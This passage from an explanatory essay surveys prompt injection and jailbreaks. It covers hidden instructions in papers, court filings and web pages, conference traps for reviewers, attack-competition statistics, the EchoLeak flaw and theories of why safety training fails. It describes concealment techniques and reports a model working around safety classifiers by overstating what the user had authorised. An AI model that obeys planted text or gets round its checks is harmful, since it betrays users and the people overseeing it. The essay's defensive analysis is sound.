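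Anthropic writes in Claude's constitution that rules "often fail to anticipate every situation", and it prefers judgment in most cases. In one of the constitution's examples, a company has set Claude up as customer support for a single software product, and a user asks a general coding question. Claude can usually help, because the company would probably want it to. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, presumes the company would not want this. His reading is plausible too, since the company pays for every answer and may not want to run a free coding service. Claude cannot ask which reading is right, because no one who can speak for the company is in the conversation.

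Users can also exploit an assistant's room for judgment by claiming that the author of a rule they want to get around never thought of their case. Anthropic acknowledges this risk and favours firm rules when mistakes would be severe or when flexibility would reward manipulation. On that view, an assistant might bend the rule about dates, but it should keep to a ban on sharing customers' addresses even if the ban occasionally blocks a harmless request. If it keeps to a rule that gets in the user's way, it can at least tell the user. The owner could then type 12/03/2027 into the booking page herself.

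## Hidden instructions

The last version of the order confirmation included a line in white type instructing the workshop's assistant to give the delivery date as 30 June. The owner can't see that line, and the supplier has no right to decide what her assistant tells her. These are separate problems, since some hidden instructions are legitimate and some prompt injections are visible. People tend to use "hidden instruction" and "prompt injection" for the same thing because the two problems often occur together.

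### Visibility and authority

A hidden instruction is one that the model reads but a person looking at the same material does not notice. In a prompt injection, an attacker gets a model to treat text without authority as an instruction, whether or not anyone can see the text. An instruction can therefore be hidden or visible, and it may or may not be part of a prompt injection. The workshop can provide examples of all four combinations.

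| | The owner can see it | The owner can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Its author has authority | Her own question about the delivery date | The system prompt's rule about writing dates in full |
| Its author has none | A printed note telling AI assistants to recommend the supplier's saddles | The white line about 30 June |

Neither instruction in the upper row is an attack. The owner never sees the system prompt, but the company that built the assistant is entitled to write one. Whether an instruction in the lower row is an attack depends on what its author wants. A supplier that used large black type to tell assistants to report 30 June would be attempting the same attack as one that used white type, but would be more likely to get caught. The note about saddles is a milder attack, because an assistant that obeyed it would present the supplier's advertising as its own advice. A printed note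 asking AI readers to mention that the warehouse closes on public holidays is not an attack.

Authority also covers only certain matters. The supplier decides when it delivers, and the assistant should normally take its word for that, but the supplier does not decide what the assistant reports. Many disputes about real cases involve someone using authority over one thing to control another.

### From typed commands to planted ones

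In September 2022, Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the directions and produce a joke phrase. GPT-3 produced the phrase, even when the request included a warning that the text might contain a trick. A day later, Willison (2022) proposed calling this "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*.

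The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an attack on databases. A program is vulnerable to SQL injection if it builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed as her name, because a visitor can type a command instead and delete the records. Programmers prevent this by passing the command and the data to the database separately. Willison hoped language models might eventually allow the same separation, but by April 2023 he thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, with their design at the time.

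In these early attacks, the attacker typed the text openly, and the victim was the developer whose program passed it to the model. After a recruitment company released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, strangers soon got it to post threats to overthrow the president.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described how an attacker can plant instructions in a web page or an email for someone else's assistant to read. They called this indirect prompt injection. One of their targets was Bing Chat, which could read whatever page a user had open in Microsoft's browser. Their demonstration page hid instructions in ordinary text at font size zero, and these made the chatbot try to coax personal details out of the user, even if the user hadn't asked about the page.

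Goodside had nobody to hide his instructions from, but an attacker who plants text in a page that the victim will look at has a good reason to make it invisible. Hiding still isn't essential, and Greshake and colleagues list it as one of several delivery methods, along with emails and text that users copy and paste themselves.

The trick of hiding text from people is much older than language models. Walsh (2026) points out in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* that website owners were using white text on white backgrounds to influence search engines 25 years ago.

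### Why a model can read what a page does not show

A PDF file contains instructions for drawing a page and, usually, text that software can extract without drawing anything. People rely on the extractable text to search a document, copy passages and have it read aloud, but it may not match what appears on the page. Similarly, a web page's file contains words and style rules for displaying them, and a program that extracts only the words can ignore the rules that make some of them invisible.

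Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, tested hidden instructions with a fake council page about bin collections. The page contained six instructions for AI readers, five hidden in different ways and one in plain view. The extraction software dropped two of the hidden ones, which were in a code comment and an image description. The other four reached the model looking like any other text on the page.

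Whether a hidden line reaches a model therefore depends on the software that passes the page to it. A model that receives the page as an image would normally miss white text on a white background. Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026) lists optical character recognition (OCR) among the tools that pick up such text, but this seems to be a mistake, because OCR also works from an image of the page. Lin's *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) suggests finding hidden text by comparing OCR output with the text extracted from the file.

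### Requests for praise in research papers

*'Positive review only'* (Nikkei Asia, July 2025) reported that research papers from 14 institutions in eight countries contained hidden prompts for any language model a reviewer might use. The papers were preprints, which authors post publicly before or during peer review. Lin searched for similar phrases and found 18 such papers, one more than the newspaper had. Ten asked for a positive review, three told the model to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three supplied an outline for the whole review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention.

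A paper's authors have no authority over how a reviewer judges it, only over its content, so these requests are attacks. One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin replies that a real trap would contain an instruction that doesn't benefit the author, such as one to review a completely different paper. All 18 prompts favoured the authors, which makes the defence hard to believe. Some authors may not have thought about it much, though, since many of the prompts are nearly identical and probably spread by copying. *Hey, Neurips and ICML* traces the idea to a post by Jonathan Lorraine in November 2024 and a paper by Rui Ye and colleagues a month later, both meant to expose the problem.

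It is less clear that the prompts worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a simple test of a prompt from a real preprint. The model ignored the request to leave out negatives, and it gave the paper a very high rating with or without the prompt. In Lin's own test, hidden prompts made no difference when the user explicitly asked for criticism. But Lin also cites work by Ye and colleagues in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) also reports higher ratings in controlled studies of several review systems, and it found that rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI scores by an average of 0.45 points. So a well-designed injection can change a review, but nobody has shown that any of the 18 papers got a better review this way.

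Lin calls the number 18 a lower bound, because authors could put a hidden prompt in the version they submit for review and remove it before posting the paper publicly.

### Traps set by conference organisers

The organisers of ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, used hidden instructions to check whether reviewers who had agreed not to use language models at all were using them anyway. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The organisers compiled a list of 170,000 phrases, chose two at random for each paper, and hid an instruction in the paper's PDF telling any language model to include both in its review. There are about 14 billion possible pairs, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use the right two by accident. The organisers estimated the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001, and a person checked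 every case.

The hidden instructions exposed 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of the total, by 506 reviewers who had promised not to use a model. The conference rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of those reviewers. Reviewers could easily have avoided detection by editing the text, so the method probably caught only the careless ones.

This is better evidence than the 18 preprints that hidden instructions work outside the laboratory. In hundreds of cases, a model followed instructions that its user had not noticed. In the organisers' tests, most models obeyed more than 80 per cent of the time. But these instructions only requested two harmless phrases, and models might be less likely to obey a request for praise.

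The organisers had the right to set rules for reviewers, and these reviewers had accepted them. But the organisers had no authority over the reviewers' assistants, which received the instruction as part of a document and should have treated it as information. The trap was a prompt injection with a legitimate purpose. An assistant that followed OpenAI's or Anthropic's rules would have ruined the trap by telling the reviewer about the concealed instruction, so the method should catch fewer people as models improve.

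NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, also hid prompts in papers in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes how Sören Auer, a reviewer, found one when he converted a paper from PDF to Word. He couldn't tell who had written the prompt, but he assumed it was the paper's authors and rejected the paper. He changed his mind when he found another prompt in a second paper.

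### A court filing

On 24 July 2026, a man representing himself in a Connecticut court filed a motion that contained instructions, in tiny white type, for any AI model reviewing the document. The model was to make its output agree with him and work towards reversing a clerk's decision against him. Someone at the court noticed odd patches of white space, and Judge Walter Spader ordered the man to explain himself at a hearing.

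In the visible part of the motion, the filer asked the judge for much the same result. That was legitimate, because the judge had the authority to decide and the other side could read the request and reply. In the hidden part, the filer addressed software that the judge or the other side might use, without telling them. Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, quotes Spader as writing that a filing depends on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote".

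The man said he had been auditing the court's AI systems, which was also the preprint author's defence and has the same weakness. He could have tested the systems by requesting two harmless phrases, as ICML's organisers did, but he requested a result in his favour. He also kept hiding text after the court warned him. According to Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026), the hidden text in the later filings consisted of a joke, a greeting and a link to a video. These didn't instruct a model to do anything, so they were not prompt injections. The judge took away his right to file electronically and let the case continue on paper.

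The attempt couldn't have influenced the court, which uses no AI to process documents. It could have affected the opposing lawyers if they had asked an assistant for a summary, but none of the accounts reports that this happened. In an earlier case in Brazil, the court did use AI. Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* reports that the AI flagged a hidden demand for superficial scrutiny and that the lawyers were fined $16,000.

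### The sixth problem

The algebra quiz in Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, is a harder test of the definitions. The quiz had five problems and an optional challenge. A second version looked the same on the page, but its extractable text included a sixth problem, to solve

t² − 11t + 24 = 0.

It also included instructions aimed at AI readers, such as one to name the company that made the model. Howard gave each version to two assistants, Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. Both solved only five problems and the challenge when given the ordinary version, but they also solved the sixth problem when given the altered one, correctly answering t = 3 or t = 8.

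Neither Claude nor Codex visibly obeyed the instructions aimed at AI readers. Codex wrote that it was treating embedded notes to AI as content, not instructions, but it still solved the extra problem. Both assistants told the user that the problem was in the file's text but not on the visible page, and Claude said it had included the answer for completeness.

Howard counts this as a security failure because untrusted text enlarged the job that the assistants thought they had. It did, but the instruction "Solve for t" got its authority from the user, who asked for the quiz to be solved and didn't say that she meant only the printed part. A teacher might have hidden a problem by accident while editing, in which case a complete answer sheet should perhaps include it. Solving the problem and saying where it came from was reasonable, since the user could simply cross out the answer. Adding the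 answer without comment, or following a hidden step that sent an email, would have been much worse.

The experiment ran each assistant once with each version, so it can't show how often this happens. It does show that a model can recognise instructions addressed to AI and still accept extra work that looks like the rest of its task.

### Notes that anyone can see

The visible instruction on Saxton's bin page was also addressed to AI assistants. Saxton asked about the bins through three routes, each with a model that had received the four instructions. All three models gave the correct price and collection days, listed the instructions as untrusted text and did not follow them. The page's six instructions included requests to run a command, email private files and tell the user that the service was free.

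Saxton also came across real pages with instructions openly addressed to AI readers. One was a software company's documentation, which included a note instructing any AI reading it to fetch an index file first. The company has no authority over a stranger's assistant, but as with a project's README file, a programmer who asks an agent to use the software would probably want it to follow the note. The same note would deserve suspicion if the agent had opened the page to check a price and the "index" were on an unrelated website.

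### The 2026 competition

Most of the cases so far involve a single document or a few runs. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition that produced the largest set of measurements. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran the competition with government institutes and several AI developers, and offered $40,000 in prizes.

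The organisers wrote 41 scenarios in which an agent does an ordinary job and reads something that an attacker can alter. In 18 the agent uses tools such as email or shopping systems, in 15 it works on code, and in 8 it operates a computer through its screen. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing message. The attacker wants the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

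An attempt was one try against one model in one scenario. After the organisers removed duplicates, 464 participants had made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2 per cent) had succeeded. Success rates by model, which leave out four scenarios from an opening round, ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants saw each result before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 attempts. The overall success rate would be 12.8 per cent if measured against those submissions alone.

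An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed the attack in its final reply. A program checked the action, and a language model checked the reply. In the email scenario, the agent had to present a normal summary with no sign of anything odd. Dziemian and colleagues required concealment because users tend to read only the final reply. Many products also show a log of the agent's actions, but few people will check a long one. The attacker's text could therefore be visible in the email, as long as the reply showed no sign of its effect. Seven scenarios used only the program and did not check for concealment.

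The requirement lowers the rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and its reply passed the check in about 53 per cent of those, which gives the 8.5 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 23.7 per cent of the harmful actions passed both checks, so its final rate of 0.5 per cent implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2 per cent of attempts. In most of those, its reply would have given an attentive user some clue, but that would not undo an action such as sending an email to the wrong person.

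Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability in a single turn, meaning one round of work by the agent after it reads the attacker's text. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew which action they had to cause. A dishonest supplier would not know what the owner had asked or which tools her assistant had. The organisers also had some developers' extra safety filters turned off.

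The bound applies to those generous conditions. A skilled attacker could still beat the average, because the rates include beginners' attempts, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Attacks over several turns, which the competition did not allow, might also work better. At least one attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

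The researchers then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. Of these, 2.5 per cent worked on Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 53 per cent on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model. The 44 attacks that had originally worked on Opus succeeded against the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time, while none of the attacks that had originally worked on Qwen succeeded against Opus. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. So an attacker who finds a way past a strong model can probably use it widely.

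The 13 models date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to attack. The researchers added Gemini 3 Pro for this second test, and 16 per cent of the attacks on it succeeded, compared with 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's general ability was only weakly related to its resistance to attacks, so developers' training methods probably matter more.

### What repetition does to a low rate

Ten independent attempts on each order confirmation raised the chance of at least one success from 15 per cent to about 80 per cent. Repetition has the same effect at much lower rates. If each attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. An attacker needs 139 attempts for an even chance of success at 0.5 per cent, and eight at 8.5 per cent. Sending 200 emails costs almost nothing, so a success rate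 of 0.5 per cent offers less protection than it seems to.

Real attempts are not independent, though, as the competition's figures show. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, an average of 324 per scenario. If each attempt had independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of success, all 324 attempts would have failed in about 20 per cent of the scenarios, or roughly seven. In fact, every attempt failed in 24 scenarios. Participants did not spread their attempts evenly, which explains part of the difference, but successes were probably also concentrated in scenarios where the model was weak.

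Attempts also depend on each other in other ways. Participants saw how a model responded and changed their text, so a failure could improve the next attempt. They also reused text that had worked elsewhere. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker who has found a good text therefore has a much better than 0.5 per cent chance of success, while one who keeps sending a bad text may never succeed. The 63 per cent figure is best read as a warning about low success rates, not as a prediction for any particular set of 200 emails.

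### How common such text is on the web and in email

The competition measured how often determined attackers succeed, but not how common attacks are. In 2026, Google researchers searched for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that stores 2 to 3 billion web pages in each monthly snapshot. They looked for typical phrases, used Gemini to judge whether each passage was out of place on its page, and had people check the results. Most phrase matches came from harmless articles about prompt injection.

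Some of the remaining instructions were jokes, such as telling the assistant to change its tone, and some were meant to add useful context to AI summaries. Other site owners wanted assistants to promote their business or stay away from the site, and one tried to send them to a page that never finishes loading. A few pages contained instructions meant to steal data, and several contained instructions for the reader's assistant to delete all the files on the user's computer. Google thought the deletion instructions were unlikely to work and found little sign of the more advanced methods that researchers had already published.

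The malicious group grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not give the number of pages, so the increase could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The search would also have missed unusual wording, and the archive leaves out most social media. The results show that such text exists and suggest that it is spreading, but they do not measure how likely an assistant is to encounter it.

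The security company Forcepoint published the results of its own search in the same week. It found instructions that gave complete details of a PayPal payment for any agent able to make one. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the same templates appeared on several sites, which suggested to Forcepoint that some people were using shared tools. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

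By July, another security company, Zscaler, had documented two real campaigns. One used a fake software documentation page to tell coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that Zscaler tried the page on its own agent with 26 different models, and four made the payment. These payments happened in Zscaler's test, so they don't show that the criminals received money from anyone's agent.

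There is even less evidence for email. In October 2026 the security company Barracuda described phishing messages that carried a dangerous attachment for the recipient and a hidden instruction for the recipient's AI assistant. If the recipient overlooked the message, the instruction could lead the assistant to present it as legitimate or urgent in its summary. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and mentions no one who opened the attachment because of an assistant's summary. Such a case would be hard to identify because the attachment was meant to trick people who read the email themselves.

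## Bypassed safeguards and leaked information

The white line about 30 June was a prompt injection, an outsider's attack on the workshop's owner. The owner could also be the attacker. Suppose she asks her assistant for a safety certificate for a bicycle with faulty brakes, and rewords the request until the assistant writes one. The company that built the assistant forbids this, and the bicycle's buyer is the person most likely to get hurt. Her request is called a jailbreak because attacks are named for who is working against whom, and here the user is working against the company.

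### Jailbreak or injection

In a jailbreak, the model correctly recognizes the speaker as someone who may give it instructions, such as its owner, but the particular instruction isn't allowed. In a prompt injection, the model accepts an instruction from someone who had no right to give it any. Chu surveyed 116 papers on the security of agents and traces every attack on their use of tools to this kind of misplaced trust. A prompt injection can also ask for something ordinarily allowed, such as having an email assistant forward a price list, which is theft only because the wrong person asked for it.

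In 2022, strangers got a recruitment company's Twitter bot to threaten the president. This was a jailbreak, because they were using the bot themselves and got it to write something that safeguards are meant to prevent. It was also a prompt injection, because the company meant their posts as material for the bot to answer, and the bot followed the instructions in them instead of the company's.

Safeguards can also fail without an attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes cases from the company's own use in which Mythos 5.1, while trying to finish the user's task, worked around safety classifiers (programs that check for forbidden requests) or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This and similar behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the replies that Anthropic monitored. Irrelevant text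 can also weaken a safeguard, as when distractors lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on a test of social bias.

### Two proposed causes

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) describe a jailbreak as a case where a model refuses a request, P, but gives an on-topic answer to P when it receives a modified version, P′. They propose two reasons why safety training doesn't prevent this.

One is that the goals of training can pull against each other. Developers train a chat model to predict text, to follow instructions and to avoid harm, and most requests let it do all three. As a rough picture, say that refusing a request gains s on the safety goal and costs h on the other two, so the model refuses when

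s > h.

For a plainly worded harmful request, safety might favor refusing with a strength of s = 5, while the other goals favor answering with a strength of h = 2. An attacker can't make the request less harmful, but can word it so that refusing conflicts more with the other goals. If this raises h to 6, h exceeds s and the model answers. No model literally does this calculation, but it shows why the obvious remedy, raising s for everything that sounds dangerous, would also make the model refuse some harmless requests.

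The other proposed cause is that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model understands. A model first learns from an enormous and varied collection of text, and safety training uses a much smaller one. If U is the set of inputs that the model understands and S the set on which it has learned to be careful, the danger lies in

U \ S,

the inputs that belong to U but not to S. An employee whose manager tells her not to quote trade prices over the phone won't put them in a letter either. A model's training may not carry over in this way, so it can understand an unusual request perfectly well and answer it as if the rule did not exist.

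Wei and colleagues built attacks from both ideas and tried them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They started with 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, then tried the best attacks on 317 new harmful requests that neither GPT-4 nor Claude would answer when asked plainly. The attacks succeeded on more than 96 per cent of the requests, including all 32 from the developers' testing. Any on-topic answer counted as a success, however poor, so the figures measure how often the models failed to refuse and give little indication of how much the answers would have helped an attacker, though the researchers had the impression that the answers were often informative.

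An attack can work for reasons its designer never thought of, so success alone is limited evidence for either cause. To test whether the conflict between goals was the cause, Wei and colleagues reversed the key instructions in one attack so that following them no longer made refusal difficult, and GPT-4 then gave no forbidden answer to any request. The evidence for the gap in coverage is more indirect, because the researchers had no access to the companies' training data and could only argue that it probably contained nothing like their more unusual inputs.

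They also predicted that making models bigger would not solve the problem. A bigger model trained towards the same goals would still have the conflict between them, and the gap may even widen because the model understands more kinds of input. They concluded that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

### What later work adds

The two causes are still the usual explanation, but later work has refined them more than tested them. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis and notes that the reasons for particular failures remain poorly understood. It uses the domains of language in a model's training to describe more precisely when safeguards fail.

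*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the gap in coverage directly by combining attacks that a model could resist one at a time, on the theory that the combination would fall outside its safety training. The paper reports that combined attacks did get through and presents this as support for the second cause. The first cause may also contribute, because a combined attack is more unusual than its parts but may also give the model more reason not to refuse. I would call the support weaker if the two causes were easier to separate in an experiment.

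The causes also overlap in theory. A model might have learned to refuse conflicting requests if its safety training had included enough examples of them, so a conflict between goals can look like a gap in coverage. The distinction is still useful because it suggests different fixes, either changing what training rewards or widening the range of examples.

The prediction about size has been fairly accurate. Mythos 5.1 is more capable than earlier Claude models, but Anthropic found that it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. In the 2026 prompt-injection competition, models' general ability was only weakly related to their resistance to attacks.

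### How recent models do

Anthropic offers its strongest model under two names. Claude Mythos is for vetted organisations, and Claude Fable is the same model with extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the current version, 5.2, but much of the published detail is about earlier models.

Recently reported success rates for prompt injection are low. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of real ones, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3 per cent, since at that rate there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no successful attacks (0.977¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05). Attackers don't choose their scenarios at random, so the real rate could be higher still.

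Two other tests come from Gray Swan, the company behind the 2026 competition. It ran one of them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarises the results for Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos.

| Test | What the rate measures | Model | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark | Attacker's success after 15 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5 |
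| | | Claude Fable 5 | 2.8 |
| | | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 |
| Gray Swan and the UK institute, 19 scenarios | Attacker's success in one attempt | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 18 |
| | | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 14 |
| | | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.1 |

The number of attempts could explain most of the twentyfold difference between the 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 and the 0.1 per cent for Mythos Preview. If there is a 2.0 per cent chance that at least one of 15 independent attempts succeeds, each attempt has a chance of about 0.13 per cent. Mythos 5.1 did better on the indirect injection benchmark than any earlier Claude model, according to its system card.

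Anthropic used a third way of counting in a test of its browser extension. It gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and reported the share of all attempts that succeeded. A single success in one environment would add very little to that rate, although a real attacker might need only one.

VentureBeat reports that attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0 to 78.6 per cent, depending on the setting, the number of attempts and whether extra safeguards were on. Of the developers it compared, only Anthropic had at the time published either results for different numbers of attempts or results with safeguards on and off. A low figure from a developer that publishes neither is hard to interpret.

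Jailbreak results are harder to compare because developers often describe them in words rather than numbers. Anthropic found no "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, though less serious ones may exist. It described the cybersecurity safeguards on the earlier Fable 5 as extremely difficult but not impossible to break. Its tests of harmful requests instead measure how often the model gives an undesirable response. Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in long conversations, and better on Anthropic's own website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions. It was also somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not check, so a user who says she is a licensed inspector might get help that Opus 5 would refuse.

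Long conversations can seriously weaken a model's safeguards. VentureBeat reports that when Promptfoo, an outside company, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, jailbreak success rose from 4.3 per cent at baseline to 78.5 per cent over several turns. GPT-5.2 is now an old model, but the gap is a good reason to check how long the attacker's conversations could run when interpreting any jailbreak rate.

### What safeguards cost

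A safeguard that refused every request would stop all jailbreaks, but it would also stop every harmless request. Even a more selective safeguard can easily stop more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is malicious, and that a classifier catches 99 per cent of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. It will stop about 100 harmless requests for every malicious one.

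When a classifier flags a request to Fable, the system can soften the effect by passing the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's early figure that fewer than 5 per cent of Fable sessions involved a fallback, and describes the filters as quite sensitive. Anthropic's later changes suggest that this description was right. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an August update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent. Users had been triggering them with questions about symptoms or lab results. Anthropic presumably thought most of the requests it now lets through were harmless.

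Because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the gap between their scores is an unusually direct measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that, in Anthropic's own results, the gap is 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The same post reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of the model ran on the fallback model. A safeguard against one kind of misuse may therefore switch the user to a model that is easier to attack.

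Anthropic deliberately chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at cybersecurity. It accepts that the classifiers will still block some harmless work, though it expects this to happen less often than with Fable 5 at launch. Models can also refuse requests themselves, but Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless ones about sensitive subjects. Training can involve the same trade-off, however. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests in Claude Code, its coding agent, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

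### Where the information lies

Leaked information can come from the model's context, from the tools and accounts an agent can reach, or from the model's training data.

The model already has all the text in its context, so often only its own behaviour keeps that text from the user. Models in IH-Benchmark followed limits on disclosure about four times out of five. Within hours of the release of Fable 5.1, a jailbreak researcher known as Pliny the Liberator published what he described as its system prompt, a file of 2,195 lines. Penligent, a security company, disputes some reports that he hacked the model, saying there is no public evidence that anyone reached Anthropic's servers, the model's weights or customer data.

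The harm from such a leak depends on what the developer put in the prompt. Users of the workshop's assistant can do little with the rule about writing dates in full, but if the prompt contains the password to the supplier's ordering system, they can order brake cables at the workshop's expense. It is safer for developers to assume that users will eventually read the system prompt, and to keep passwords somewhere else.

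An assistant's tools and accounts usually give it access to far more information than its context contains. The context may hold a two-page confirmation, while the assistant can also search ten years of the owner's email. Ordinary software limits what the assistant can open, but the model chooses what to open within those limits, and injected text can influence that choice.

### Three conditions for theft

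An attacker can use injected text to steal information only if the agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, even if the model follows every instruction it reads.

Say the owner has an email assistant that can search her mailbox, read new messages and send replies. A dishonest supplier sends her an email with a hidden instruction telling the assistant to look up what his competitors charge and send him the list. Because the assistant can do all three, he will get the prices unless the model resists the instruction.

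The developer could remove access to private data by letting the assistant see only the message it is answering. The assistant might still obey the supplier, but it would have no competitors' prices to send.

Removing untrusted text is hard. Blocking strangers would not help, because the supplier is a regular contact. Old messages in the mailbox can also contain instructions, and even the owner's own replies may quote what other people wrote to her. To exclude all untrusted text, including the supplier's instruction, the assistant would have to work only with text that the owner had written or checked herself.

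The third option is to let the assistant read everything but send nothing. It might still collect the prices as instructed, but only the owner would see the list. The developer would have to block every way of sending data out, including web access, because a request for a web page can carry data to whoever runs the site. Letting the assistant write drafts for the owner to approve protects less well, since she may not notice a list of prices at the bottom of a long message.

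Each of these changes removes a feature the owner probably wanted in an email assistant. They also prevent only theft, since an assistant that can't send anything could still tell her that the cables will arrive on 30 June.

The three conditions don't have to hold at the same time. Chu describes how a document from a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and change what the agent does in an unrelated session weeks later. An assistant that reads the web on Monday and its owner's mail on Friday may therefore meet all three conditions, although neither session does alone.

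### EchoLeak

In June 2025 a research group called Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, a critical flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Copilot could read both a company's internal information and email from outside, and the flaw allowed internal information to leave the company. An outsider could have obtained confidential information that Copilot could access for an employee by sending that employee a single email, even if the employee clicked on nothing.

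Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, before it became public, so customers had nothing to install. The company knew of no customer whose data had been taken, but the episode shows what an attacker could have reached in a widely used product. Much of Copilot's purpose is still to combine private documents with outside email, so its safety continues to depend on Microsoft closing any other route by which that data could leak.

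### Training data

Leaks of training data are different because the information is in the model's weights, so an attacker needs neither an injected document nor access to anyone's account. A model can memorize some passages and repeat them word for word, especially those that occur many times in its training data. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got ChatGPT to reproduce such passages, some of which contained personal details (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*). This is closer to a jailbreak than to a prompt injection, since the attacker is the user, and Wei and colleagues include leaks of personal information among the things that safety training should prevent.

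That result concerns a model from 2023, and developers now describe precautions. Anthropic removes duplicates from its training data, which should reduce memorisation, and its web crawler does not access pages that require a password or sign-in. Personal details on public pages can still end up in the training data. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has separate sections on prompt injection in coding, computer use and browser use, but none on extracting training data.

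The larger change is that an attacker can try to reach more private information. In 2023 most chatbots had little of it beyond their training data and the current conversation, whereas an agent may have access to a whole mailbox. The training data of Fable 5.1 ends in June 2026, so its weights can't contain a price that a supplier quoted the workshop in October, but the owner's assistant can find that price in her email.

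## Why models obey text without authority, and whether this can be repaired

The software that runs the workshop's assistant labels every email "tool" before passing it to the model, and developers train models not to follow instructions in text with that label. Models sometimes follow them anyway. A model might correctly identify the text as coming from an email and still obey it, or it might misidentify the source. Its replies would look the same in both cases, so Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined what happens inside models before they reply. They concluded that models infer who is speaking mainly from how the text is written.

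### What the role probes found

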